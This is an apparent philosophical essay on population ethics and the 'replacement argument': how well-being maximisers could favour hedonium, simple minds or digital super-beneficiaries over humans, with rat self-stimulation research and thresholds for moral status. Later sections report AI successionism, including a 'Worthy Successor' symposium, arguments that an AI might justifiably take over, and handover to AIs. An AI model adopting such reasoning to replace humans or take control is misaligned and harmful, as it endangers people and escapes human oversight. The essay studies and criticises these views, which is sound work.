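Population A consists of 1,000 people at well-being level 100. In population A+, the same people are just as well off, and another 1,000 exist at level 20. The newcomers' lives are worth living and they take nothing from anyone, so A+ seems no worse than A. In population B, all 2,000 people are at level 65. The average is higher than in A+, at 65 instead of 60, and there is no inequality, so B seems better than A+. If so, B is also better than A, although everyone in B is much worse off than anyone in A. Repeating these steps leads back to the Repugnant Conclusion, that population Z, a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, is better than A.

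In another version, called benign addition, the original people all rise to 101 when the newcomers arrive. This makes the first step even harder to reject, because anyone who rejects it must say that a change can make the world worse even though it benefits everyone already there and gives the newcomers lives worth living.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. O'Brien explains that they can also say it has little practical importance, because a population like Z might need more than a trillion people. A United Nations survey collected 65 estimates of how many people the Earth can support, and only one was as high as a trillion. Most were between 8 and 16 billion. Michael Huemer, who defends the conclusion, also argues that overcrowding could lower total well-being. If doubling the population more than halved average well-being, the larger population would be worse on the total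 view.

These defences depend on how many resources each human needs. Just staying alive takes a lot, and dividing the same food among more people can leave all of them hungry. Farms already raise small animals in enormous numbers, including between 250 and 600 billion crustaceans in 2017, according to one estimate that O'Brien cites. Many farmed animals may have lives that are not worth living, so the present numbers do not amount to a large total of well-being. But if farms can raise this many animals, huge populations of small, contented ones might be possible, and it is easier to control how many mice are bred than how many children people have.

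*Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* follows an earlier and longer LessWrong post by the same writer, which uses benign addition but changes who the newcomers are. In one version they are paperclip maximisers. Each has a life barely worth living, which the post takes to mean that its existence leads to at least one extra paperclip. Each also wants a slightly different kind of paperclip, so that they don't all benefit from the same ones. For example, one wants purple plastic paperclips two centimetres long, and another wants silver iron ones. The existing humans each gain one unit of well-being when the newcomers arrive. The next step takes resources from the humans and uses those resources to make paperclips, and then the process repeats. It ends with a vast number of paperclip maximisers and a few humans whose lives are barely worth living.

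In the other versions, the newcomers are animals that feel slightly more pleasure than pain, or people who lack sympathy for others but are somehow prevented from doing harm. An asteroid then approaches, and either the humans or the more numerous newcomers can be saved, but not both. Everyone is equally well off, so a maximiser saves the newcomers. The post calls this the "Genocidal Conclusion", that humanity ought to be exterminated and replaced with creatures whose preferences are easier to satisfy.

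Replacing the newcomers in this way removes a common defence of the Repugnant Conclusion, which is that a life barely worth living may still contain love and adventure, with enough misfortune to nearly cancel them out. That may be true of humans, but if a mind can have almost any goal, its life could be worth living without any of these things. The post gives the example of a creature whose only desire is to live for one second and then die. Creating it and killing it one second later would fully satisfy it.

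A commenter objected that the post assumes the new population has a larger total. Even if a trillion happy mice are worth more than one human, the resources for one human may not support a trillion mice. The objection is correct, which is why the argument needs the premise about efficiency. Mere addition compares populations of any size, but an agent with limited resources can choose only among populations that those resources can support.

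### Routes to a more efficient mind

Shulman and Bostrom defend that premise for digital minds. They define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and list nine ways such beings might arise. Many of these would work together, and someone who doubts one of them could still accept another.

Digital minds would cost less to support than humans. Housing and transport for humans are expensive compared with computing, and a digital mind would not fall ill or grow old. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. Digital minds could also reproduce as fast as anyone could supply hardware. A copy would be an adult from the start, so replacing one digital mind with another would require no pregnancy or upbringing.

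Designers could also raise well-being by removing limits on pleasure. Human pleasures fade with repetition and depend on appetites such as hunger, but an engineered mind's pleasures need not. Designers might also be able to create pleasures more intense than any that humans feel. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal affects those chances nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and an engineered mind could have pleasures as strong as those pains. Shulman and Bostrom regard such intense pleasures as more speculative.

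A digital mind might also run thousands of times faster than a brain and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. This improves efficiency less than it seems to, because at moderate speeds, running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, which could instead run two minds. Greater speed mainly lets one individual benefit from resources that would otherwise have gone to many.

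Objective list theories offer limited protection against this argument. A digital mind could know more than any human, pursue long and complicated projects without losing motivation, and start life with a perfect moral character. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that even friendship might be reducible to parts such as loyalty and mutual understanding, which designers could provide more efficiently. That is the most doubtful of these suggestions, since someone who values friendship may deny that efficiently combining these parts produces friendship.

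The simplest way to increase satisfaction is to create minds whose preferences take few resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. The wish about stars has already come true, and satisfying it for a billion minds takes no more stars than satisfying it for one, so the only resources needed are those for the minds themselves. On a desire theory, an agent could then keep reducing the resources used per mind until it reached the smallest system whose preferences count.

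This route does not require the mind to be conscious if preferences are just whatever best explains goal-directed behaviour. Critics might set a stricter standard by excluding unreasonable preferences, such as the grass-counter's, or by requiring that the mind approve of its own desires and feel joy when they come true. Shulman and Bostrom think that designers could meet most such requirements. A mind could want love, knowledge and achievement, much as humans do, and find them in a virtual world using few resources. Under stricter standards, a satisfied mind would therefore need more resources, but perhaps still fewer than a human.

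Nozick described a similar being in 1974. His *utility monster* gains far more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose, so utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Humans benefit less and less from additional resources, but the monster goes on benefiting. Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worthwhile as the best human life. It is not hard to imagine millions of lives, though, and a large enough population of ordinary beings could add as much to the sum as one monster. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries could have this effect through either the welfare of each individual or their numbers. The replacement argument differs mainly in that the agent has to decide whether to create such beings, whereas Nozick's monster already exists and demands resources.

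Maximising average instead of total well-being may not prevent humans from being replaced. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. He starts with 100 humans and replaces them one at a time. Each replacement raises both the total and the average, so a world without humans is best on both views. He stipulates these numbers and says it is an open question whether AI systems can have well-being at all.

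Hong finds the same result for prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the recipient is. A simple version adds up the square root of each person's well-being. The table compares his super-beneficiaries with the humans and simple minds of the earlier example, for a budget of 1,000,000.

| Design | Number of minds | Total | Average | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
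| Humans (cost 1,000, well-being 100) | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Simple minds (cost 1, well-being 1) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Super-beneficiaries (cost 100, well-being 10,000) | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Humans do better than simple minds only on the average view, and that view favours super-beneficiaries over both. Prioritarianism strengthens the case for simple minds. They have ten times the humans' total well-being, but if we add up the square root of each life's well-being instead, their sum is a hundred times the humans', because this sum is higher when the same total is spread over more lives.

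### Comparing one mind's preferences with another's

All these calculations put the well-being of different minds on one scale. Hedonists might be able to do this by comparing what happens in different brains. It is harder for desire theorists, because different minds' utility functions have no common unit.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why desire theories have difficulty comparing well-being between people. Each person's preferences form a separate ranking of possible states of affairs, and nothing in one ranking connects it to another. But some comparisons are obviously true. If a person gives five dollars to provide a child with a mosquito net, the child can expect to gain much more than the donor loses. A desire theory that could not account for this would be false, so defenders of desire theories need to add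 something to the rankings.

One way to compare satisfaction across minds is to score each mind from 0, for the worst outcome it can imagine, to 1, for the best. Suppose a human reaches 0.6 and a mind that wants fourteen stars reaches 1. The earlier budget supports either 1,000 humans, with a total score of 600, or 1,000,000 star-wanters, with a total of 1,000,000. Using the same scale for every mind stops any of them from counting for more because its preferences are stronger, but it gives a large advantage to minds that are easy to satisfy.

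Greaves and Lederman mention another option, scoring an outcome by its position in each ranking. Suppose that tied outcomes share a position and the lowest position is 0. A human who distinguishes 1,000 outcomes and gets one in position 600 scores 600, so 1,000 humans score 600,000. The star-wanter distinguishes only two outcomes and scores 1, so a million of them score 1,000,000 and still win. But if each human distinguishes 10,000 outcomes and gets one in position 6,000, the humans score 6,000,000 and win. The result therefore depends on how finely the humans rank the alternatives, even when nothing else about anyone's life changes.

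The agent could respond by designing a mind that prefers more stars to fewer, up to a million. The universe already contains more than a million stars, so every such mind would score 1,000,000. If each one needed no more resources than the original star-wanter, humans would again score far lower for the same resources.

Shulman and Bostrom object that methods like these, which use only the structure of preferences, can give a thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. The methods also ignore the feelings we normally use to judge how much someone wants something. An alternative is to base the weights on what the parties would agree to in a negotiation, but this gives powerful agents more weight, which comes close to "might makes right". Harsanyi proved that under certain assumptions one should maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, but his theorem does not determine the weights.

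One could also treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that can be compared across minds. Greaves and Lederman think this idea is promising but largely unexplored. If human desires were 10,000 times as strong as the star-wanter's, the humans' total of 600 would become 6,000,000, and they would have the higher total. The agent would then look for minds that need few resources and have strong desires. Whether it could find any would depend on what makes a desire strong. Without knowing that, a desire theorist cannot say how large a human's w is compared with the star-wanter's.

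### Minds that nobody creates

So far, possible minds have mattered only as designs the agent could choose to create, and a mind's well-being has counted only if that mind exists. One could instead give weight to what possible minds would want, even if they are never created.

The essayist niplav (2023) argues that counting the preferences of possible people quickly leads to trouble. Suppose parents could select genes that give their children a very strong preference for having been born. On this view, humanity should grow as fast as it can, and most of the new people should have these genes, even though they might be no happier than people are now. The mind with the strongest preference for existing might not resemble a human at all, and niplav suggests it could be a web of diamond the size of a bacterium.

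Neither niplav nor the other writers discussed here ask what would happen if every possible preference had equal weight, but the answer takes only a few lines to derive. For any utility function u, there is an opposite function −u that ranks all outcomes in reverse. If one possible mind wants as many paperclips as possible, another wants as few as possible. For any outcome x, their combined score is

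u(x) + (−u(x)) = 0

Every possible utility function pairs with its opposite in this way, except complete indifference, which is its own opposite and scores zero. So every outcome scores zero in total, and the agent has no reason to choose humans, hedonium or empty space over the others. With infinitely many functions, it is unclear what "equal weight" means, but any weighting that gives opposites the same weight and produces a finite sum has the same result.

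One could instead give simpler utility functions more weight, for instance by halving a function's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. A function that needs 1,000 more bits than another would then have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less weight. If human values are complex, they would count for almost nothing, and simple minds would have nearly all the influence. But the simple minds would mostly cancel each other out, because reversing a utility function takes only a short extra instruction. The paperclip maximiser and its opposite would therefore have similar weights. Which of them has slightly more depends on the programming language used to measure length, so the difference gives little reason to make paperclips.

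The opposites no longer cancel if each possible mind's desires count only when they are about its own existence. Leaving a mind that wants not to exist uncreated satisfies it without using resources, and doesn't conflict with another mind's desire to exist. The minds that do want to exist compete for resources, so the agent satisfies the most desire by creating those with the strongest desire to exist relative to the resources they need. This is the same ratio w/c, with the strength of the desire to exist in place of well-being, and it may well favour niplav's web of diamond.

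Counting only existing preferences would not reliably prevent such results. As niplav points out, one of those preferences might be for as many copies of itself as possible. If an agent also counted each new copy, each one would give it more reason to make others, and it could end up filling the universe with them.

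## What wireheads and paperclip maximisers test

In human lives, pleasure, satisfied desires and worthwhile activities mostly occur together. Tomasik estimates that what he wants for himself matches what would make him happiest about 90% of the time. This overlap makes it hard to tell which of the three is good in itself. An agent that designs minds can supply one without the others, so it matters a great deal which one it is told to maximise.

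The imagined beings in this debate separate pleasure, satisfied preferences and length of life. A wirehead has only pleasure, a successful paperclip maximiser may have only satisfied preferences, and the creature that wants to die after one second has complete satisfaction but almost no life.

### Five beings and four theories

The table adds two more beings, hedonium and a mouse on a drug that keeps it in almost constant pleasure. It also divides desire theories into a simple version, which counts every desire, and a stricter one, which counts only desires the being approves of having. To keep the cases distinct, we assume that the wirehead enjoys the current, the paperclip maximiser feels nothing, and hedonium feels pleasure but wants nothing.

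| Being | Pleasure | Preferences | Endorsed preferences | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirehead | Very good: the pleasure is intense, whatever its source | Depends on whether it wants the current more than everything it has given up | Bad if it wishes it did not crave the current, good if it approves | Poor: it has pleasure but no knowledge, friendship or achievement |
| Paperclip maximiser | No value: it feels nothing | Very good: it gets its paperclips | Very good: keeping its goal leads to more paperclips, so it approves of the goal | Mixed: it has knowledge and perhaps achievement, but no friends |
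| Drugged mouse | Good: it feels almost constant pleasure | Good: it wants little beyond what the drug provides | No value: it presumably has no attitude to its own desires | Poor: pleasure is the only item it has |
| One-second creature | No value, unless the second is pleasant | Perfect: its only desire comes true | No value, unless it also approves of the desire | Almost no value: it has no time for anything on the list |
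| Hedonium | The best possible use of the resources | No value: it wants nothing | No value: it has no desires to approve of | Poor: pleasure is the only item it has |

None of these cases refutes all four theories, because in every row at least one theory implies that the being's life has little or no value. Someone who finds hedonium worthless has a reason to reject hedonism but can still hold a desire theory. Seeing nothing good in a paperclip maximiser's success is a reason to reject simple desire theories, but not hedonism. Each case also relies on a judgement that defenders of the theory it targets can reject, as hedonists do when they welcome hedonium.

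Objective list theories handle these cases best, partly because philosophers draw up their lists to fit judgements about such cases. But these theories may still imply that the paperclip maximiser achieves something valuable. Shulman and Bostrom mention an account by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas on which an achievement is more valuable the more it results from practical reasoning, and turning a galaxy into paperclips would take a great deal of it.

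Even if the theory rated the drugged mouse's life as poor, the agent could still replace humans, because it compares lives by well-being per unit of resource. Suppose an objective list gives a human life a score of 100 and the mouse's life a score of 1 for its pleasure. The agent prefers mice if the resources for one human life can support more than 100 mouse lives, and on O'Brien's figures a human eats as much in a lifetime as 24,000 mice. To avoid this result, the theory would have to give the mouse's life a score of zero, for instance by holding that pleasure has no value in a life without knowledge or love.

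### Wanting without liking

James Olds discovered a real precedent for the wirehead by accident at McGill University in the early 1950s. He was giving a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain as it wandered around an open space. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock.

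Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported an experiment in which rats could press a lever to send an electric current into their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever delivered current for three hours and did nothing for another half-hour. The researchers compared the two periods by recording in how many 30-second intervals the rat pressed at least once. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, in the middle of the brain, pressed regularly for long stretches while the current was on. At some other sites the rats avoided the current, and at many it made no difference.

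Later experiments showed how strong the effect could be. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a review, reported that a rat without any reward pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With electrodes in the best places, rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Some sites did not sustain such high rates. A rat with an electrode in the septal area might press 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for a whole day.

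Olds also checked whether the rats were seeking the current or pressing the pedal compulsively because they were shut in a small box with it. Hungry rats ran through a maze to reach the pedal, and their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day but 12 on the fourth. They had received no current yet on those runs, so they must have remembered it and wanted more. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. They endured more pain for the brain current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

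None of this shows that the rats felt pleasure, because Olds classed a site as rewarding if rats worked to stimulate it, whatever they felt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review of the later research, suggests that the electrodes may not have caused much pleasure. When experimenters switched on the same electrodes without making the rats work for it, the rats suddenly began to eat, drink, mate or look after young. Psychiatric patients with similar electrodes felt sudden sexual urges or urges to drink, and they too pressed buttons to get more stimulation. The current seems to have created appetites, which are distinct from pleasure.

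The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have spent decades separating wanting from liking. Researchers in this field judge how much a rat likes a taste from its facial reactions, some of which several species share, and how much it wants something from how hard it will work to get it, as *On the physiology of jouissance* explains. The two measures can change independently. Raising a rat's dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, makes it run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it. Blocking dopamine does the opposite. But according to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, neither reliably changes how much the animal likes the food. Injecting an opioid drug into certain small "hotspots" in the brain does increase a rat's liking reactions to food, as *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans* reports.

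Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made neurons in part of rats' amygdala sensitive to light, so that a laser could activate them. When the laser came on as a rat encountered an electrified rod, which rats normally dislike, the rat became attracted to the rod and shocked itself repeatedly. When the laser came on with sugar instead, the rat pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and pairing the laser with cocaine had the reverse effect.

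Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with the rod to find out which neurons were responsible. In one group of 26 rats, the laser could activate every type of neuron in this area. In another group of 19, it could activate only neurons with one kind of dopamine receptor. Both groups took about 14 shocks a day over three days. Control rats took fewer than two, and on the first day they spent about two minutes kicking bedding at the rod, which is how rats defend themselves against threats. On the fourth day the laser stayed off, and the stimulated rats' average fell to two or three shocks. In another test, these rats climbed over a barrier the size of a shoebox to touch the rod again, on average ten or more times in twenty minutes.

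To test whether the laser simply felt good enough to be worth the pain, Nguyen and Berridge let the rats switch it on by itself, without shocks. Many did, some of them very often, but eleven did not. Those eleven had still taken about 14 shocks a day, compared with about 17 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, though with so few animals the test could have missed a real one. For at least some of the rats, the laser seems to have made the rod desirable without being much of a reward in itself.

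### What a maximiser would be measuring

These results matter for a satisfaction maximiser because it needs a way to measure satisfaction. If it measured satisfaction by how hard minds work to get things, it would count the rats at the shock rod as very satisfied, since they kept getting what they worked for. It could then fill the universe with minds that crave something, get it constantly and never enjoy it. A hedonist would see no value in this. A hedonist's maximiser would need to produce liking, but the methods for detecting liking depend on rats' facial expressions and the chemistry of animal brains. A digital mind has neither, so anyone designing one would need a theory of what liking is.

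A desire theorist has a different problem, because the rats did get what they wanted. Tomasik agrees that liking should take priority over wanting, but he suspects that a desire theory can usually explain why. People who want something without liking it, such as many drug addicts, tend to wish they didn't want it, and this second desire can outweigh the first. That explanation may work for people, but rats presumably have no wishes about their own desires.

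Tomasik also describes a pig whose overriding desire is to be tortured, even though it hates every moment of it. Such a mind is possible in principle. In an artificial mind, for example, a "stop" signal from the emotional centre might be reversed on its way to the part that controls behaviour. Tomasik compares a brain to an electorate in which many small parts vote on what to do. In the pig's case someone has rigged the election, and he would give most weight to how the parts originally voted. He acknowledges that this brings his desire theory much closer to hedonism, and he is uneasy that it allows outsiders to overrule what a person says they want.

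None of these corrections would protect humans. A maximiser could still design minds that want what they like and approve of wanting it, whereas humans often want things that make them miserable.

### Whether minimal minds count

An agent looking for satisfaction that takes few resources to produce will keep making minds simpler until their satisfaction no longer counts, and where that happens is not obvious. Tomasik points out that one can describe animals and people as very complicated thermostats, since they too use sensors and act to keep themselves in a steady state. One could require a minimum of thought, feeling or memory before an agent's preferences count.

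Without such a minimum, even the tiny moral weight that Tomasik gives a thermostat may be enough to make the agent favour thermostats. Suppose a mouse matters ten million times as much as a thermostat. Simulating a mouse's brain would probably take far more than ten million times as much computing as running a program that compares a temperature with 22.5 a few times a second. If that program counts for as much as a thermostat on a wall, the agent should run thermostat programs instead of simulating mice. Tomasik could reply that the wall thermostat's extra parts add to its moral weight, but the agent would then compare the weight they add with the resources they require.

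Moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for their own sake, may also come in degrees. Shulman and Bostrom cite Shelly Kagan's view that the same suffering matters more in a being with greater psychological capacities. On this view, the agent would multiply each mind's well-being by its status before dividing by the resources it needs. That would count against thermostats, but it would not necessarily favour humans, because a mind could have greater capacities than ours. Some philosophers hold instead that humans have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. Even so, minds that need fewer resources might have full status too.

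Stuart Armstrong doubts that hedonium, as people usually imagine it, would be happy. *Hedonium's semantic problem* (Armstrong, 2015) begins with the crudest version, a program that keeps increasing a number called "My_happiness" and repeats the statement that it has ultimate happiness. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the unchanged program would appear to describe unlimited agony, so its labels cannot be what makes it happy.

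Armstrong thinks that symbols get their meaning from their connection with reality. If a system uses a symbol to make sensible predictions about battles, such as that someone will die in one, we have reason to think the symbol means "battle". The same applies to emotions. If a blissful moment involves recalling an earlier happy one, a program has to form, retrieve and use memories to have that moment. Specifying where the memories are stored is not enough, since anyone could put something else there. A real expectation can also turn out right or wrong. If a program keeps repeating the same moment, its expectations are either always right or always wrong, and Armstrong doubts that they are still expectations.

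Copying adds to the difficulty, because running the same program in a trillion places might amount to running it once and playing a recording everywhere else. Shulman and Bostrom raise a related doubt, that an exact copy of a mind may be the same person again, not a new one. These worries also apply to more elaborate versions of hedonium. The LessWrong post *Hedonium is AI alignment*, which argues that we should want this outcome, imagines a universe full of devices simulating an enlightened monk at the height of bliss. The monk's mind is far richer than a counter, but if each device repeats one moment of it, Armstrong's questions about memory and expectation still apply.

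Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, can agree that the counter is not happy, because its number affects nothing else and so doesn't do what happiness does. But they need not agree that happiness requires a mind as rich as a human's. A commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that he had explained what gives a symbol meaning but not what it takes to feel something. The commenter cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose conditions for a conscious experience include that the system can attend to it and act on it, and that it appears to be happening now, as part of a world. An animal might meet these conditions and be just as happy as a person. In that case the complexity of minds would limit how much pleasure fits into a given space, but hedonium would still be possible.

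Another commenter asked why a computer should need a rich inner life to feel pleasure if a human brain with a wire in it does not. Armstrong answered that a wireheaded human who never used their memories might already have lost whatever made them human. This does not quite meet the objection, which was about whether they would feel pleasure. The functionalist reply also has a gap, because if pleasure is whatever makes a system come back for more, then Berridge's rats took pleasure in the shock rod. Until functionalists have a more precise account of what pleasure does, it's hard to say how simple a happy mind could be.

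Recent research has not settled whether software can be conscious. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested two leading theories against each other by recording the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how closely a system's physical parts are integrated. The first theory leaves room for conscious software, whereas the second implies that an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. The results challenged central claims of both theories.

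Others try to assess AI systems despite the disagreement. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025) proposes using each theory to identify features a conscious system should have, then checking AI systems for them. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Rethink Priorities, 2026) combines a range of theories in one statistical model and finds that the evidence counts against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and much more strongly against it in simpler AI systems. The result depends on how much weight each theory gets. It also covers only consciousness, and a conscious system might feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant.

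### The cheapest mind above the threshold

Suppose, though, that Armstrong is right and only rich minds have well-being. Hedonium and thermostats then have none, and the agent chooses the design with the most well-being per unit of resources (w/c) among minds rich enough to have it. If further richness uses more resources without adding well-being, the agent chooses whichever of these minds needs the fewest resources.

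In the earlier example, 1,000,000 units of resources supported 1,000 humans. The simple minds that replaced them now score zero. But suppose a mind just above the threshold needs only 200 units and, like a human, has a well-being of 100. The agent can support 5,000 of these minds, for a total well-being of 500,000, compared with 100,000 for humans. The threshold has halved the best available total, but the agent still replaces every human. To avoid replacement, humans would again have to be the most efficient design available, yet much of their food, space and upbringing goes on things that have little to do with having a rich mind.

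In replies to commenters, Armstrong argued that the minimum complexity should be above the human level, because a mind also needs an environment complex enough to give its symbols meaning. Each mind would then need more resources, but many minds could share one virtual world and be part of each other's environment. He also accepts that he would probably not object if the universe contained a vast number of varied agents that explored, made choices and dealt with one another, and someone made them all as happy as possible. His argument might therefore reassure people who fear that a maximiser would leave the universe empty of real happiness, but not people who want humans to be there.

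An agent that is unsure about the threshold may still disregard it. If the simple minds do count, they have ten times the humans' total well-being. An agent that maximises expected well-being will therefore prefer them if it thinks the chance that they count is above one in ten. If each simple mind needed a thousand times fewer resources, a chance of one in ten thousand would be enough. The agent would have good reason to study the question before acting, since it could end up with nothing of value, but it would not need to be sure that the simple minds count.

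One could raise the threshold for well-being until no mind that needs fewer resources than a human passed, by requiring a body, a childhood, and friends who are not simulations. This would protect humans, but the definition of well-being would no longer be short because it would have to include the details of human life.

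## Accepting replacement, or forbidding only the killing

Someone who finds no short definition of well-being that protects humans can accept their replacement. If other minds would live better on the same resources, perhaps those minds should have the resources. One can accept this and still forbid killing anyone to bring it about.

### The case for welcoming successors

In a 2016 newspaper article, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a hedonistic utilitarian, welcomed the prospect of humans being replaced. Knutsson (2017) translates part of the article in a paper on whether utilitarians should approve of killing everyone. Tännsjö thinks it good that each generation dies and makes way for people who see the world with fresh eyes and enjoy life more than the old and tired can. If humans could likewise make way for wiser, more peaceful and more inventive beings who live far better lives,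 he thinks we should. He expects the change to begin with genetic improvement and continue with artificial intelligences, and he imagines a night sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot".

The comparison with generations has some force. Hardly anyone alive today expects to see the year 2200, and few people think this makes the world of 2200 worthless. Anyone who is content for strangers to inherit the Earth, but objects to happier strangers, has to explain why the happier ones would be worse heirs. The answer that they are not human resembles answers people once gave about other races. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. They suggest that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made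 of.

That principle removes one reason for preferring humans without giving a reason to prefer anyone else. If a digital mind has a claim not to be killed, so does a human who functions and feels as it does. The principle also does not cover minds that work very differently from ours, the kind a maximiser would probably make. Shulman and Bostrom accept that we might owe such minds different treatment, but they do not accept that the difference would justify ignoring a mind whose needs matter more than ours.

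Another defence, which Tännsjö uses in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), is that intuition is a poor guide to very large numbers. Nobody can picture billions of billions of lives, so he gives little weight to the feeling that a vast population with modest lives must be worse than a small, very happy one. He also warns against judging which world is better by asking which one we would like to live in. Someone who recoils from a universe of small contented minds could be making either mistake.

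Tännsjö compares ten billion blue whales with an enormous number of ordinary people. The whales eat well, never worry and never fall fully asleep, and each collects 1,000 units of happiness in eighty years. The people sleep for a third of their lives, are depressed for another third and are quite happy for the rest, which leaves each with one unit. According to the Repugnant Conclusion, enough of these people would be better than the whales, and Tännsjö doubts that this is repugnant.

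Readers may side with the people simply because they are people, a reason Tännsjö would reject. If the ten billion happy lives were human and the barely worthwhile ones belonged to whales, readers would probably be reluctant again to prefer the barely worthwhile lives. Tännsjö would reply that this reluctance concerns what the lives contain, not how many there are. That is a fair defence of the Repugnant Conclusion, but it doesn't help much with replacement, because much of people's dislike of replacement concerns what the successors' lives would contain.

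As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not endorsed killing humans to make room for successors, and he may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind. In the 2020 article, Tännsjö assumes that people ought to produce the better of two worlds if they can do so without violating any constraints, such as one against killing innocent beings. This explains what he means by "better", but it does not commit him to such constraints. According to Knutsson, Tännsjö thinks that a doctor ought to kill one healthy patient whose organs would save five others, if there were no bad side effects.

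### Rich successors and simple ones

Tännsjö's robots are wise and inventive as well as blissful, which makes them easier to welcome. But if hedonium produced more pleasure from the same resources, his hedonism would favour hedonium over the robots.

Recent advocates of replacement by AI also describe rich successors. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. A newsletter about the article, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, adds that it was held in New York the previous September and that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that AI might carry the flame much further, and create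 bliss and kinds of moral value that humans cannot imagine.

Others favour succession for reasons other than well-being. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He has faith in what he sees as the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. A total utilitarian could not accept intelligence as the standard, since a very intelligent system might feel nothing. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, argues that advanced AIs are literally our descendants, because they inherit our culture and will pass it on. He says evolved creatures tend to indulge descendants, even very different ones. One reader replied that people rarely value descendants as such, and care instead about particular people and humanity.

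In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander sets conditions for accepting AI successors. He looks for consciousness, and would be more willing to accept AIs that were distinct individuals. He also cares about art, philosophy and curiosity. A paperclip maximiser would study physics to build better machines, but it might have no use for music. A satisfaction maximiser would ignore Alexander's conditions whenever simpler minds produced satisfaction more efficiently. People who accept succession on his terms therefore reject the outcome that the replacement argument predicts. Simple successors would be acceptable to hedonists who welcome hedonium, and to anyone who thinks that satisfying a trivial preference is as good as satisfying any other.

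Critics disagree about whether succession needs a philosophical answer. Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, would rather have humanity's actual descendants spread over the planets, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total utility. She would support building a worthy successor only if human extinction were nearly inevitable. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, explains the appeal of such ideas psychologically. Believing that humans are not worth preserving is one way for people to relieve the tension they feel when they build a technology they consider dangerous. If Kulveit is right, the belief's popularity is weak evidence for it, but it could still be true.

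*Alignment and succession*, a partial defence, presents critics with a dilemma. If they say that everyone should pursue their own desires, they have no complaint against an AI that pursues its desires by taking over. If they instead say what makes outcomes valuable, replacement might be best by their own standard. The first half seems to overlook the view that people may pursue their own desires within limits that protect others. The second half is right about any theory that values something humans produce inefficiently.

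It is hard to say how common these views are, and the two assessments here are impressions rather than counts. Vox calls the views increasingly influential. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people hold them but that those who do are in positions of great influence.

Writers also confuse succession with handing over control. In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander distinguishes "true successionism", the view that AIs should take over even if they kill humans or ignore their interests, from "handoverism", the view that AIs in control might serve human interests well. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Such AIs would not necessarily replace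 anyone, but they might find the case for total utilitarianism convincing. Zvi Mowshowitz opposes a handover in *Being Against Handoverism*, but he thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

### Killing everyone for a slightly larger sum

Knutsson's paper discusses the killing explicitly, starting from a standard objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that one should only minimise suffering. A world without sentient life contains no suffering, so a negative utilitarian who could painlessly kill everyone apparently should do so. Philosophers have made this objection since the 1950s, often while favouring traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally.

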